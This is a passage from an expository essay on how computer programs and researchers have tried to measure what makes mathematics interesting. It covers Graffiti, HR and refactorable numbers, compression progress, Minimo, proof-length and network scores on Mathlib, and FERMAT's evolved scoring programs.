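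Most inequalities of this kind are worthless even when true. One filter, the beagle heuristic, rejects conjectures whose two sides mean nearly the same thing, such as "x is at most x + 1". Another, the dalmatian heuristic, keeps a new conjecture only if it gives a tighter bound than every earlier conjecture about the same quantity for at least one graph in the database.

Suppose the database contains three graphs: a triangle, a star (one central node joined to three others) and a path of four nodes in a row. We want upper limits on the chromatic number. The *degree* of a node is the number of edges that meet there.

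| | Triangle | Star | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatic number | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of nodes | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest degree + 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Number of edges + 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nodes on the longest path | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the first conjecture is that the chromatic number is at most the number of nodes. It passes because there is nothing to compare it with. The second, that the chromatic number is at most the highest degree plus 1, passes because it gives 3 for the path, where the first gave 4. The third, that it is at most the number of edges plus 1, is true but fails because it doesn't give a lower limit than the accepted conjectures for any of the three graphs. The fourth passes because it gives 3 for the star, where both accepted conjectures give 4.

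A graph's highest degree plus 1 is never more than its number of nodes, so the first conjecture would have failed if it had come last, and it is now redundant. Fajtlowicz removes redundant conjectures by hand and restores them if somebody disproves the stronger one.

The test is much like Wolfram's criterion for theorems of logic, that they don't follow from simpler ones earlier in his list. Graffiti also rejects a limit that follows trivially from earlier limits, such as their average, because it can't be lower than all of them. It does this just by comparing numbers for the graphs it has stored, so it doesn't need to work out what follows from what, which can be very hard.

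If the database never changes, the test eventually runs out of things to select, as Wolfram's criterion does. In the example, the best limits so far are 3, 3 and 3, and the true values are 3, 2 and 2. Each new conjecture has to lower at least one limit by at least 1, so at most two more can pass. Graffiti avoids this because people keep disproving its conjectures. Each counterexample adds a new graph to the database, and limits that were useless for the old graphs may be the best ones for the new graph.

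A conjecture can pass Graffiti's tests and still be false. Graffiti's conjecture 18 states that the chromatic number plus the radius (the smallest distance within which some node can reach all the others) is at most the highest degree plus the number of nodes with that degree. For the triangle this gives 4 ≤ 5, for the star 3 ≤ 4 and for the path 4 ≤ 4. The conjecture held for every graph Graffiti checked, but a graph theorist found a counterexample. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, still counts Graffiti as extremely successful, with more than 60 papers about its conjectures.

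This success depended on Fajtlowicz giving Graffiti quantities that graph theorists already cared about. Many of these take a computer a long time to calculate, so any simple bound on them is useful. The dalmatian test would pass just as many conjectures about quantities that nobody cared about.

### HR's measures, applied to the primes

Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, who also wrote the survey of discovery programs, developed HR in the late 1990s. HR starts with some basic concepts and examples, such as the whole numbers and which of them divide which. It keeps a table of examples for each concept and makes new tables from old ones with ten *production rules*, such as combining two tables or finding everything that isn't in a table.

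If a new table is identical to an old one, HR conjectures that the two definitions are equivalent. In algebra, for example, it found that the only element of a group that stays the same when multiplied by itself is the identity element, which acts like 1 in ordinary multiplication. HR passes conjectures in algebra to Otter, a program that looks for proofs. If Otter fails, another program looks for a counterexample. HR adds any counterexamples to its data and recalculates its scores.

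One concept can lead to about 20 new ones, and any two can combine into a third, so HR has to choose which to develop. It rates each concept by a weighted sum of measures, and the user sets the weights. Colton and colleagues describe several of the measures as inversely proportional to some count. In their simplest form they are:

- parsimony = 1 / (size of the concept's table)
- novelty = 1 / (number of times HR has seen the same sorting of the examples)
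- comprehensibility = 1 / (number of old concepts used to build this one)

Colton and colleagues also define a measure that applies to all the programs they studied:

- applicability = (examples in the database that fit the concept) / (all examples in the database)

Suppose HR is given only the numbers from 1 to 10. The primes among them are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so "prime" has an applicability of 4/10, or 0.4. Its table has four rows, which gives a parsimony of 1/4, or 0.25. The table for "a divides b" has 27 rows, one for each pair of a number and one of its divisors, so its parsimony is about 0.04, and the narrower concept, "prime", scores higher on this measure.

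"Prime" sorts the ten numbers into two groups. If no earlier concept sorts them the same way, its novelty is 1. If HR then defines "not prime", which produces the same two groups, the novelty falls to 1/2. HR can build "prime" from two older concepts, divisors and the number of divisors, so its comprehensibility is 1/2.

For conjectures that two definitions are equivalent, HR also measures surprisingness, which is the share of the concepts used in either definition that are used in only one. If one definition uses three concepts and the other four, with two in common, then three of the five concepts appear in only one definition, and the surprisingness is 3/5, or 0.6. This fits the mathematician John Conway's advice that a good conjecture should be "outrageous". HR gives a higher rating to concepts that appear in surprising conjectures, so it is more likely to build on them.

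People chose all these measures and weights. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) builds on HR but has a program learn the measures instead.

### Are refactorable numbers interesting?

HR's best-known concept is the *refactorable number*, a number that is divisible by the number of divisors it has. For example, 9 is refactorable because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3, but 10 is not, because it has four divisors and isn't divisible by 4.

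HR found 14 number sequences that its creators thought interesting and that were missing from the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a large database that mathematicians use to look up sequences. One was the sequence of refactorable numbers. It later turned out that two mathematicians, Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper, had already defined these in 1990 as tau numbers. HR wasn't first, but the rediscovery counts in its favour, because it had picked out a concept that people had independently thought worth a paper.

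The concept also led to some real mathematics. Colton used a computer to look for a perfect number (one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, like 6 = 1 + 2 + 3) that is also refactorable. He found none and then proved that none exist. Another conjecture implied that a refactorable number that is a perfect square is never divisible by the number of ways to write it as a product of two different numbers, counting both orders. Colton found no exception up to a million, and attempts at a proof failed. A longer search then found three exceptions, the smallest of which was 36,360,900. That number is the square of 6,030 and has 135 divisors. Leaving out 6,030 × 6,030 gives 134 ways to write it as a product of two different numbers, and 134 divides it.

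Sceptics reply that this is recreational mathematics. Refactorable numbers are fun to play with, but they haven't made anything else easier to prove or understand. Concepts of this kind are also easy to invent. If you list ten simple quantities for each number (the number itself, how many divisors it has, the sum of its divisors and so on) and ask when one quantity divides another, you get 90 definitions without using any measure of interest. The refactorable numbers would be one of them, and several others would probably be about as good.

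One theorem from the HR project supports the sceptics. It says that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then the number of its divisors is prime too. For example, 16 has five divisors, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31, a prime. The theorem looks surprising, but its proof is short and doesn't use refactorable numbers. If two different primes divided the number, the sum of its divisors would be a product of two smaller sums and therefore not prime. So the number must be a power of a single prime p, and the sum is 1 + p + p² + … , with one term for each divisor. If the number of terms weren't prime, one could split them into equal groups and factor the sum. With four terms, for instance, it equals (1 + p)(1 + p²).

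Another example is a conjecture by NumbersWithNames, a program that grew out of HR, that a perfect number written in binary has a prime number of ones, followed only by zeros. The first three perfect numbers, 6, 28 and 496, are 110, 11100 and 111110000. Colton calls this conjecture unobvious, and most people would agree. But mathematicians have long known that every even perfect number is a power of 2 times a prime that is one less than the next power of 2. The pattern follows quite quickly from this for even perfect numbers, and nobody knows whether there are any odd ones. A measure of surprise that only compares definitions can't account for such background knowledge.

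Colton's own standard is a reasonable way to judge the dispute. He writes that people may accept a new concept as an invention, but probably not as a discovery, if it has no interesting provable properties and no obvious applications to earlier results. Refactorable numbers have a few provable properties and no important applications, so they are only modestly interesting. This could change, because mathematicians sometimes find a use for a concept long after somebody defines it.

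HR's measures can't settle the matter either. The numbers from 1 to 10 include four refactorable numbers (1, 2, 8 and 9) and four primes. HR can build both concepts from divisors and the number of divisors, and each sorts the ten numbers in its own way, so they tie on all four measures above. Up to 100, there are 16 refactorable numbers and 25 primes, so parsimony even favours the refactorable numbers. The primes matter because so many theorems depend on them. HR could learn this only gradually, from the conjectures it went on to make.

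### What the programs had in common

Besides AM, Graffiti and HR, Colton and colleagues surveyed two other programs. Susan Epstein's GT described each type of graph by some starting graphs and a rule for extending them, and it could prove statements like "a graph is a tree if and only if it is connected and has no cycles". A program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues built diagrams of points and lines step by step and proved that some were impossible to draw. One of its theorems was that the diagonals of a parallelogram can't be parallel.

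Colton and colleagues found six ideas that came up repeatedly in these programs. A conjecture should be plausible, which usually means that it fits all the available examples. Concepts and conjectures should be new, surprising and easy to understand, apply to enough cases, and serve any task the user has set. But two programs could apply the same idea in opposite ways. One could discard the concept "even prime" because 2 is its only example, while another could value it because it leads to the conjecture that there are no others. AM and GT treated a concept with no examples as dull, but still made the conjecture that it had none.

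The programs also differed in how much the user could steer them:

| Program | What the designers supplied | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| AM | 115 concepts and over 240 heuristics | Name a concept during a run, which raised its rating and that of related concepts |
| GT | Rules for ordering its projects and dropping concepts with few examples | Pick "focus" concepts for it to concentrate on |
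| Graffiti | Quantities that interest graph theorists, and the filters | Add quantities, restrict it to one type of graph, delete weak conjectures |
| Bagai and colleagues' program | Points, lines, relations between them, and a simplest-first search | Almost nothing, except perhaps how many theorems to produce |
| HR | Production rules and measures | Set the weights, or give it a classification to reproduce |

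The program by Bagai and colleagues seems the most independent, since nobody guided it during a run. But it could produce only theorems stating that a particular diagram is impossible, and its designers had decided in advance that such theorems were worth having. Of the five programs, only Graffiti and HR added anything new to mathematics, and only Graffiti was developed and used by mathematicians.

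All five programs had derived criteria, in the sense introduced earlier. This was partly deliberate. Colton and colleagues advise programmers to give a program a definite task where possible and to measure interest by how close a result comes to completing it. Without such a task, the program has to guess how much good mathematics a new idea will lead to. Some scores can improve later, as HR recalculates several of its measures when it finds a counterexample, and a concept's novelty falls as similar ones appear. But the weights the user gives to qualities such as a short definition or a surprising conjecture stay fixed throughout a run.

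## Interest measured by learning progress and by the structure of proofs

Several researchers have looked for criteria that, unlike HR's, don't require a user to set weights. Some define interest by how much a learner improves by studying something, so a theorem can be interesting to a beginner and dull to an expert. Others try to estimate importance from the mathematics itself, using the lengths of statements and proofs and the links between them.

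### Rewarding the bits a learner saves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known learner-based criterion in papers of 2006 and 2009. It treats learning as data compression. A learner that has spotted a pattern in its past observations can store them in fewer bits, because it can store the pattern once and add only what the pattern leaves open. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain that the count covers both the learner's model and the bits it still needs to spell out the data. Otherwise a learner could seem to save bits by memorising everything inside the model. The reward for studying something is the fall in this total:

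reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

| What the learner studies | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence it already knows | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A sequence with a pattern it can find | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

Suppose the last sequence has 1,000 digits and the second half repeats the first. The learner still needs 500 bits for the first half, plus perhaps 100 to describe the rule. Once it has found the rule, it gets no more reward from the sequence.

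The same thing happens in arithmetic. Adding up the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and so on gives the running totals 1, 9, 36, 100, 225. Someone who wants to store a thousand of these totals needs a long list, until she notices that they are the squares of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, which are the running totals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. She can then replace the list with a one-line rule. By Schmidhuber's criterion, the totals are interesting only while she can still discover this rule, so working out a hundred more afterwards is not interesting.

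Rewarding an agent for surprise, meaning how badly it predicted what it saw, is simpler but fails when the agent can watch television static. The agent can never predict the next dot, so static stays surprising, while anything with a pattern becomes less surprising as the agent learns. Static eventually gives the most reward, so the agent keeps watching it. Rewarding compression progress avoids this problem because static can't be compressed, however long the agent watches it.

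Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011, rewards a candidate for being unlike earlier ones. Gangloff groups it with learning-based rewards because both depend on the searcher's own history, but the two can rate the same thing differently. A new run of coin tosses differs from every earlier run, but the searcher learns nothing from it. A student who rereads a proof she has seen five times and finally understands it makes progress without novelty. A measure of novelty also depends on how one groups things. The sum 48,271 + 90,356 is new if each sum counts separately, but not if all additions count as one kind.

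Learning progress is the broader notion, and can mean improvement at any task, such as predicting the weather or winning at chess. An agent that seeks it is intrinsically motivated, because it explores for the sake of learning, much as monkeys will work at a puzzle without a food reward.

Compression progress gives no reward for static that an agent can't compress, but it can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a machine prints 1,000 random-looking bits every morning and, every evening, the 60-bit key it used to generate them. An agent that knows the machine's method can then replace the 1,000 bits with the key, which saves about 940 bits. The agent would be rewarded for this every day, forever, without learning anything that helps with anything else.

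### Conjectures that are barely provable

Minimo, a system that Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, applies a related idea to theorems. It works in a small formal language called Peano. *Peano* (2022), the paper on that language, suggested that using computation to work out what makes some statements more interesting than others might be an important goal. One part of Minimo proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) says that the language model that proposes the conjectures learns only from the system's own output.

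Minimo favours conjectures that its prover can only just prove, because the prover has nothing to learn from a trivial conjecture and no proof to learn from if the conjecture is too hard. As the prover improves, the conjectures it can only just prove get harder, so the system can set itself harder problems without a person choosing them.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a rough model in which the time needed to find a proof grows exponentially with the length of the shortest one, so computing power alone extends a prover's reach slowly. Suppose each extra step doubles the time. A prover that can make a million attempts then reaches proofs of about 20 steps, and with a thousand times as many attempts it reaches only about 30. A lemma can do more. If it replaces 25 steps of a 40-step proof with one, the proof falls to 16 steps, which a million attempts can reach. So a prover that wants to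 get far has to find good lemmas and definitions, and a reward for difficulty doesn't directly encourage finding them.

Gangloff objects that how hard a result is to prove depends as much on the prover as on the result. A prover that doesn't know the rule for sums of cubes might find "the first thousand cubes add up to 250,500,250,000" barely provable, because it has to do 999 additions. Minimo's criterion would favour this conjecture, although proving it would teach the prover little beyond repeated addition.

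Minimo has so far found and proved theorems in arithmetic and other elementary subjects. Barkeshli and colleagues propose testing whether systems of this kind keep making new and interesting discoveries for as long as they run. The researchers know of no system that has passed this demanding test.

### Forecasting the next breakthrough

Compression progress is hard to use in practice because the learner can measure the reward only after doing the work. A system with a million possible projects can't try them all to see which are worth trying. It could train a second model to predict the reward, but the correct predictions change as the system learns, measuring each reward takes a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which of many examples caused an improvement.

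Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future progress. They argue that this is closer to everyday speech, in which people call something interesting when they feel there is more to learn about it. They then ask whether past progress can predict future progress.

One proposal combines what the system already knows with the new object into a single string of zeros and ones. The new object may be noise, have a pattern of its own, or reveal a shorter way to describe what the system already knew. The proposal treats the last case as the most interesting. For each amount of computing effort, there is a shortest description that the effort allows. More effort can shorten it but never lengthen it, so a graph of length against effort looks like a descending staircase, and each drop is a breakthrough. The final level is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length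 of the shortest program that prints it. No general method can calculate this length, so a learner partway down can't always check whether more drops remain.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the best predictor of another drop is how recent the last one was. Suppose the last drop came from a model of m bits, and the learner has now considered every model shorter than t bits. The chance of any further drop is then roughly

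2^−(t − m)

so every extra bit of stagnation halves it. This contradicts some practical methods, which mainly look at how large the latest improvement was. In the theory, the size and number of earlier drops hardly matter.

The formula has an error term in the exponent that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, so the result is useful mainly for long stagnation. For a string of a million bits that logarithm is about 20, so the formula can't be used to tell a gap of 5 bits from a gap of 10.

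The forecast also depends on a *prior*, an assumption about which strings the world tends to produce. Under the length prior, the string itself is typed at random, so short strings are more likely. Under the algorithmic prior, a program that prints the string is typed at random, so strings with short programs are more likely. Under the speed prior, strings whose short programs also run quickly are more likely.

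Suppose the best description so far has 1,000 bits and the learner has considered all models below 200 bits. If another drop comes, the length prior predicts a saving of only about 2 bits, while the algorithmic prior predicts a new length of (1,000 + 200)/2 = 600 bits, a saving of 400. The algorithmic prior also makes a drop about 800 times as likely, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times as large from the same observations. Under the speed prior, the chance of a further drop is practically zero, because the learner would already have found a quick description. Recent progress is a better sign than old progress under all three priors, but whether to continue at all depends heavily on which prior the learner uses.

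The theory measures effort by converting the size of a model into running time with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran experiments with ordinary running times. They ran every program up to a certain size in three very simple systems: about 120 million in 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end, 34 million starting rows for Wolfram's rule 110, and 2.3 billion programs in a minimal programming language called BF. Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. When several programs printed the same string, Herrmann and Schmidhuber compared them to see how much shorter the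 shortest one became as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. The speed prior was less pessimistic in these experiments than in theory.

These results support the rule for the outputs of tiny programs (at most 11 instructions in BF). Mathematics and science may be different, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter in more structured subjects. In biology, for example, each discovery tends to raise new puzzles, so a long record of discoveries suggests that more will follow, even after a decade with few.

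The rule also ignores what the string is about. A mathematician may return to a problem after a century without progress because somebody has invented the right tool in another field. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that using such knowledge means choosing a better prior. This is reasonable, but much of the judgment then lies in choosing the prior, and their theorems don't provide a way to find a good one.

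### Definitions as abbreviations

The other approach uses the structure of proofs and doesn't need a learner. Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics stands out because definitions can shorten it so much. They model this with ordinary place notation. With only a stroke for 1, writing 347 takes 347 strokes. With extra symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes 3 + 4 + 7 = 14 symbols. One new symbol for each power of ten is enough to keep all numbers short.

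Abbreviations don't always work this well. Aksenov and colleagues compare two toy worlds. In one, only the number of each symbol matters, as with coins in a purse, and a few denominations are enough to pay any sum with few coins. In the other, order matters, as with letters in a word, and there are so many possible words of each length that a small stock of abbreviations barely shortens most of them. Order also matters in formal proofs, so one might expect abbreviations to help little in mathematics.

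They tested this on the 17 October 2025 version of Mathlib. The *wrapped length* of an entry is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in it as people wrote it. The *unwrapped length* is the number of terms in it after defined names are repeatedly replaced by their definitions until only basic terms remain. In the number example, "a thousand is ten hundreds" has a wrapped length of about ten and an unwrapped length of 1,000. The *depth* is the length of the longest chain of replacements needed to reach the basic terms, which is 3 for a thousand.

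In Mathlib, each extra level of depth roughly doubles the typical unwrapped length, while the typical wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens from the shallowest entries to a depth of about 300. One entry in algebraic geometry unwraps to about 10^104 basic terms, but Barkeshli and colleagues put its length in Mathlib at about 600 lines. Mathlib is therefore much closer to the example of coins than to the example of words.

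This is good evidence that human mathematics compresses well, but Aksenov and colleagues didn't measure a sample of dull mathematics for comparison. They argue on theoretical grounds that much dull mathematics would not compress. Their example is a long random formula of true-or-false variables that no choice of values makes true. Proving that no choice works is believed to require checking an exponential number of cases, and a system of definitions that always avoided this would refute a standard assumption of computer science.

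However, other dull mathematics compresses well. Call the statement "0 = 0" C₀, define C₁ as "C₀ and C₀", C₂ as "C₁ and C₁", and so on. Each definition contains three symbols, and each level doubles the unwrapped length, as in Mathlib. C₃₀₀ unwraps to about 10^90 copies of "0 = 0". It is true and easy to prove, but worthless. Mathematics may need to be compressible for people to use it, but that isn't enough to make it interesting.

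### Short statements with long proofs

Aksenov and colleagues propose two measures of interest based on these lengths. The first is unwrapped length divided by wrapped length, which is enormous for C₃₀₀. The second is the wrapped length of a theorem's proof divided by the wrapped length of its statement. This favours theorems like Fermat's last theorem, which a schoolchild can understand and whose proof draws on large parts of modern number theory. Gangloff says that *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (2026), by Nilay Patel and colleagues, also uses the ratio of proof length to statement length.

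Barkeshli and colleagues define a similar quantity, which they call *efficiency*:

efficiency of a theorem = (total length of all statements in its simplest proof) / (length of the theorem's statement)

If the statements in the simplest proof of a theorem add up to 2,000 symbols and the theorem itself takes 20, its efficiency is 100. Anyone who quotes the theorem can write 20 symbols instead of 2,000. The measure uses the simplest proof so that a long-winded one doesn't raise the score. But no general method can find the simplest of all possible proofs, so in practice one has to search within known mathematics, and the score can fall when someone finds a shorter proof.

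For example, the theorem about the first thousand cubes has a one-line statement, and adding the cubes one by one takes 999 steps, so the ratio for that proof is very high. But the rule about squares gives (1,000 × 1,001 / 2)² = 250,500,250,000 in one step, and the rule itself has a short proof, so the efficiency is low, as it should be.

But some routine results have no such shortcut. One example from Aksenov and colleagues is the statement that a formal system contains no proof of "0 = 1" with fewer than k symbols. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed that, in a consistent and sufficiently rich system, any proof of this statement needs at least on the order of √k symbols. If k is 10^100, the statement fits on one line, but its proof needs about 10^50 symbols. No clever definition helps, so both the ratio and the efficiency are enormous. Yet there is one such theorem for every k, and hardly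 anyone would be interested in reading them one after another.

### Theorems that support other theorems

The length of a theorem's proof indicates how much work it took to reach the theorem, but not how useful the theorem is. Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin (2024) suggested the opposite approach. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, Bengio and Malkin regard a theorem as important if it shortens the proofs of other theorems. Suppose a theorem takes 50 lines to state and prove, and saves 20 lines in each of ten other proofs. The collection becomes 200 − 50 = 150 lines shorter. If only two proofs use the theorem, the collection becomes 10 lines longer, so the theorem isn't worth including by this measure.

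This is close to Schmidhuber's rule, with the theorem as the model and the other proofs as the data. It also properly credits a reformulation that shortens many proofs.

Judging a result by how much it shortens proofs can overrate basic facts. If "a thing is equal to itself" saved just one line in each of its nearly 70,000 uses in Mathlib, it would score higher than a deep theorem that saves 1,000 lines in each of 20 proofs. This measure can also recognise a new idea too late. *Peano* counts a proof technique as useful if it would have helped with many past problems, but acknowledges that people often need only one example. Paul Erdős once used probability to study how large a network must be before it has to contain certain patterns, a question that seemed to have nothing to do with chance. That one proof showed many mathematicians the promise of what is now called the probabilistic method,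 when there were hardly any other proofs for it to shorten.

Barkeshli and colleagues also look at a theorem's position in the network of proofs. It may be a *hub*, which leads to many other important theorems, or a *bottleneck*, which connects areas that otherwise have little contact, as happened in the proof of Fermat's last theorem. They distinguish between importance in the mathematics people have produced so far and importance in the network of everything provable. A theorem might be central to existing mathematics only because of the order in which people happened to discover things. Importance in the full network would be more objective, but each statement there has infinitely many connections, and it isn't clear how to count them sensibly.

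Aksenov and colleagues propose a score that combines length with position, adapted from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. The score is based on an imaginary reader who wanders through Mathlib. At each entry, she follows one of its references with a fixed probability. Otherwise she jumps to a new entry, favoring those with high scores on the two length measures. An entry's final score is the share of her time she spends there.

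Suppose there are only four entries. Two theorems each refer to a lemma, and the lemma refers to an axiom. When the reader jumps, she lands on each theorem 40% of the time and on the lemma and the axiom 10% of the time each. She always jumps from the axiom, because it refers to nothing. The table shows how she divides her time.

| | Follows references half the time | Follows references 90% of the time |
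|---|---|---|
| Each theorem | 24% | 16% |
| Lemma | 30% | 33% |
| Axiom | 21% | 34% |

In the first column, the lemma ranks highest despite its own low length scores, because both theorems depend on it. The method is designed to pick out such lemmas. In the second column, the reader moves down to the foundations so often that the axiom narrowly ranks highest. Someone therefore has to tune the probability, most naturally by checking whether the ranking looks right to mathematicians. Aksenov and colleagues haven't published a ranking of Mathlib by this score, and they leave a systematic comparison with human judgments for later.

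### Three awkward theorems

Gangloff lists counterexamples to measures of interest that use a single quantity. One is a routine computation with a long proof. The ratio of proof length to statement length overrates such a computation, but Bengio and Malkin's measure doesn't, because hardly any other proof needs the result. Learning progress also rates it low, because a learner that already knows how to do the computation learns nothing from doing it again.

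Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes causes the opposite problem. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors are therefore all missing from the list, so no finite list is complete. The proof is hardly longer than a careful statement of the theorem, so it has a low ratio and a low efficiency. A prover of any strength would also find it too easy to count as barely provable.

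A learner-based measure does better at first, since a student new to the argument learns a trick she can use elsewhere. Once she knows it, the reward falls to zero, but mathematicians still admire Euclid's theorem decades after learning it. Schmidhuber could reply that they admire it without wanting to work on it, and that his criterion is about what to study next. That defence is fair, but it means we can't use learning progress to decide what belongs in a textbook, because the person choosing has usually already learned the material.

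The third case is a dull generalisation. Euclid's theorem implies that, for any finite set of whole numbers, there are infinitely many primes outside the set. This is more general than the original theorem, which is the case where the set is empty. It may also be missing from a program's database, so novelty search could reward it. But anyone who knows Euclid's theorem sees at once that removing finitely many primes still leaves infinitely many, so they learn almost nothing from it.

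Other generalisations are harder to recognise as routine. Suppose someone takes a 40-page proof about one kind of equation, changes a few symbols and gets a 40-page proof about a slightly different kind. The new proof is long and its statement is short, so the ratio is high. A program can recognise that the adaptation is routine only if it compares the two proofs and extracts their common argument as a lemma. The second theorem then has a short proof, and the lemma gets most of the credit.

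Each measure therefore fails on cases that another handles, which suggests combining them. Gangloff's comparison with mathematicians' selections supports this, since many measures together predict those selections better than the ratio alone does. But a combination needs weights, which again raises the question of who sets them.

### Is compression already a value?

Measuring interest by compression involves several choices, though it looks more neutral than HR's weights because nobody has to state a preference for short definitions or surprising conjectures. Someone has to decide which data to compress, since an agent rewarded for compressing shop receipts will find different things interesting from one rewarded for compressing proofs. Compressing Mathlib means compressing the mathematics that its contributors thought worth formalising. Someone also has to decide how to measure length. Aksenov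 and colleagues count tokens as people write them, partly because Lean's automatic proof methods would otherwise make some entries look much longer than they are to a reader.

A good reply is that every searcher has limited time and memory, and so needs short descriptions and short proofs. In the rough model above, where each step doubles the time, an agent a billion times faster than a person could find proofs only about 30 steps longer. Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that even very fast AI systems will have to look for the parts of mathematics where definitions shorten proofs. On this view, a preference for compression makes sense whatever the searcher's goals are.

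But shortening proofs doesn't determine which theorems are worth proving. Short proofs are useful to someone who needs those theorems, and the tower of statements built from "0 = 0" shows that one can compress things nobody needs. Barkeshli and colleagues consider setting a goal by choosing a natural class of problems, such as finding the whole-number solutions of equations, and rewarding an agent for getting better at solving them. They call such tasks "universally interesting", and solving equations probably fits that description as well as anything in mathematics. However, they write that nobody knows which objective a system for mathematical discovery should optimise.

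An agent that chooses its own projects by compression progress has a motivation as well as a selection criterion. But it has no stakes, because nothing happens to it if it stops compressing, and its preference for compression still comes from a programmer.

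## Learning interestingness from what mathematicians choose

An agent can also learn from people what is interesting. A programmer can collect cases that mathematicians have already judged and let a program work out what they have in common, instead of deciding in advance that short definitions or long proofs make mathematics interesting. Researchers have found such cases in a textbook and in Mathlib. Language models are a less direct way to learn from people, since they are trained on a great deal of human writing.

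### Rewarding a program for rediscovering a textbook

Tsoukalas and colleagues built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a theory step by step, much as HR did. The theory is a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, each linked to the entries it came from. Each step applies one of nine rules for making definitions or four for making conjectures, or sends a conjecture to an automatic prover. For example, repeating "add one" defines addition, and multiplying a number by itself defines the squares.

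Most steps produce nothing useful, so a scoring program guides the choice. It takes an entry and the current graph and returns a numerical score. The agent scores all its definitions and picks a few, favouring high scores. It then tries out some of the steps that use those definitions, scores what each step would produce, and picks a step, again favouring high scores.

A language model writes the scoring programs. It receives some of the best programs so far and writes new ones, which guide short runs of discovery. The most successful programs serve as examples for later rounds. This method is called FunSearch. In an extended version, EvoAbstract, a language model also extracts useful pieces of code from good programs every eight rounds, so that later programs can reuse them.

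To decide which programs are successful, Tsoukalas and colleagues compiled a list of 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook on number theory. A program's score is the average number of items on the list that the agent reaches in a run of up to one minute. These are the results when the agent starts with basic arithmetic, including addition, multiplication and divisibility:

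| What guides the agent | Average number of listed items found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.44 |
| HR's novelty | 5.14 |
| Five of HR's measures, equally weighted | 5.93 |
| Programs that GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 6.46 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.55 |
| The best of 64 such GPT-4o programs | 9.45 |
| FunSearch | 22.41 |
| EvoAbstract | 23.98 |

Evolution clearly helps, but the extra step in EvoAbstract may not. Its lead of about 1.6 over FunSearch could easily be chance, because EvoAbstract's average comes from only four attempts with a standard deviation of 10.50. FunSearch did slightly better from the other two starting points that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried.

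The number 24 is also easy to misread, because the list contains some ideas more than once. The agent can reach the same idea by different routes. For example, it can define an even number as one that 2 divides or as the double of some number. Tsoukalas and colleagues included such duplicates deliberately. Primality was a particular obstacle because many items on the list depend on it, and by the time an agent found it, the graph had usually grown so large that the agent rarely took the useful next steps. Even the best programs scored the concept "equals" too highly, which led to many empty statements.

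One of the best programs from EvoAbstract is a weighted sum of ten scores, with the largest weight on how many entries a concept came from or led to. It looks a lot like HR's formula, except that nobody chose the weights by hand. The criterion is still derived rather than the system's own, though this is harder to see than in HR. Gangloff describes the reward as the production of concepts, which would suggest otherwise, but a new concept earns nothing unless it is on the list. Evolution therefore favoured programs that reach the concepts the textbook's authors chose. If the list had consisted of refactorable numbers and their relatives, evolution would have favoured programs that reach those.

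Still, the programs learned more than how to recognise textbook concepts. They had to rate a concept before anyone knew where it would lead, and a rating was good if it led to listed items later. A mathematician does something similar when she guesses that a definition will prove fruitful.

### Three ways of singling out a theorem

Gangloff uses choices that mathematicians made for their own purposes, rather than a textbook list, which is small and has to be compiled for the experiment. He calls anyone who picks out results an *evaluator*. An evaluator can be a single author or everyone who writes documentation for Mathlib, and each one has a set of weights in the weighted-sum formula described earlier. Nobody can observe these weights directly, so he estimates them by assuming that evaluators are more likely to single out a theorem the more interesting they find it.

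He applies this to about 237,000 theorems that people wrote for Mathlib, with three labels:

- *Marked* theorems are those that a file's documentation lists among its main results. There are 3,205.
- *Listed* theorems appear on at least one of four lists that accompany Mathlib, such as a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
- *Named* theorems have a comment in the code that calls them by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684.

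The labels overlap surprisingly little. Of the theorems that are listed or named, only 10% are both, and the other pairs of labels overlap even less.

Gangloff then measures features that are available as soon as a theorem is proved. They include the length of the statement, the size of the proof relative to the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, the mix of subfields the proof draws on, and how improbable the wording is, as measured by a language model. He converts each measurement to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, because proofs are longer in some subfields than in others.

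He compared rankings by their AUROC, the chance that a ranking puts a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out above a randomly chosen one that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. He also asked a language model to judge each theorem from its statement.

| Ranking by | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
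| Longest chain of results beneath the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
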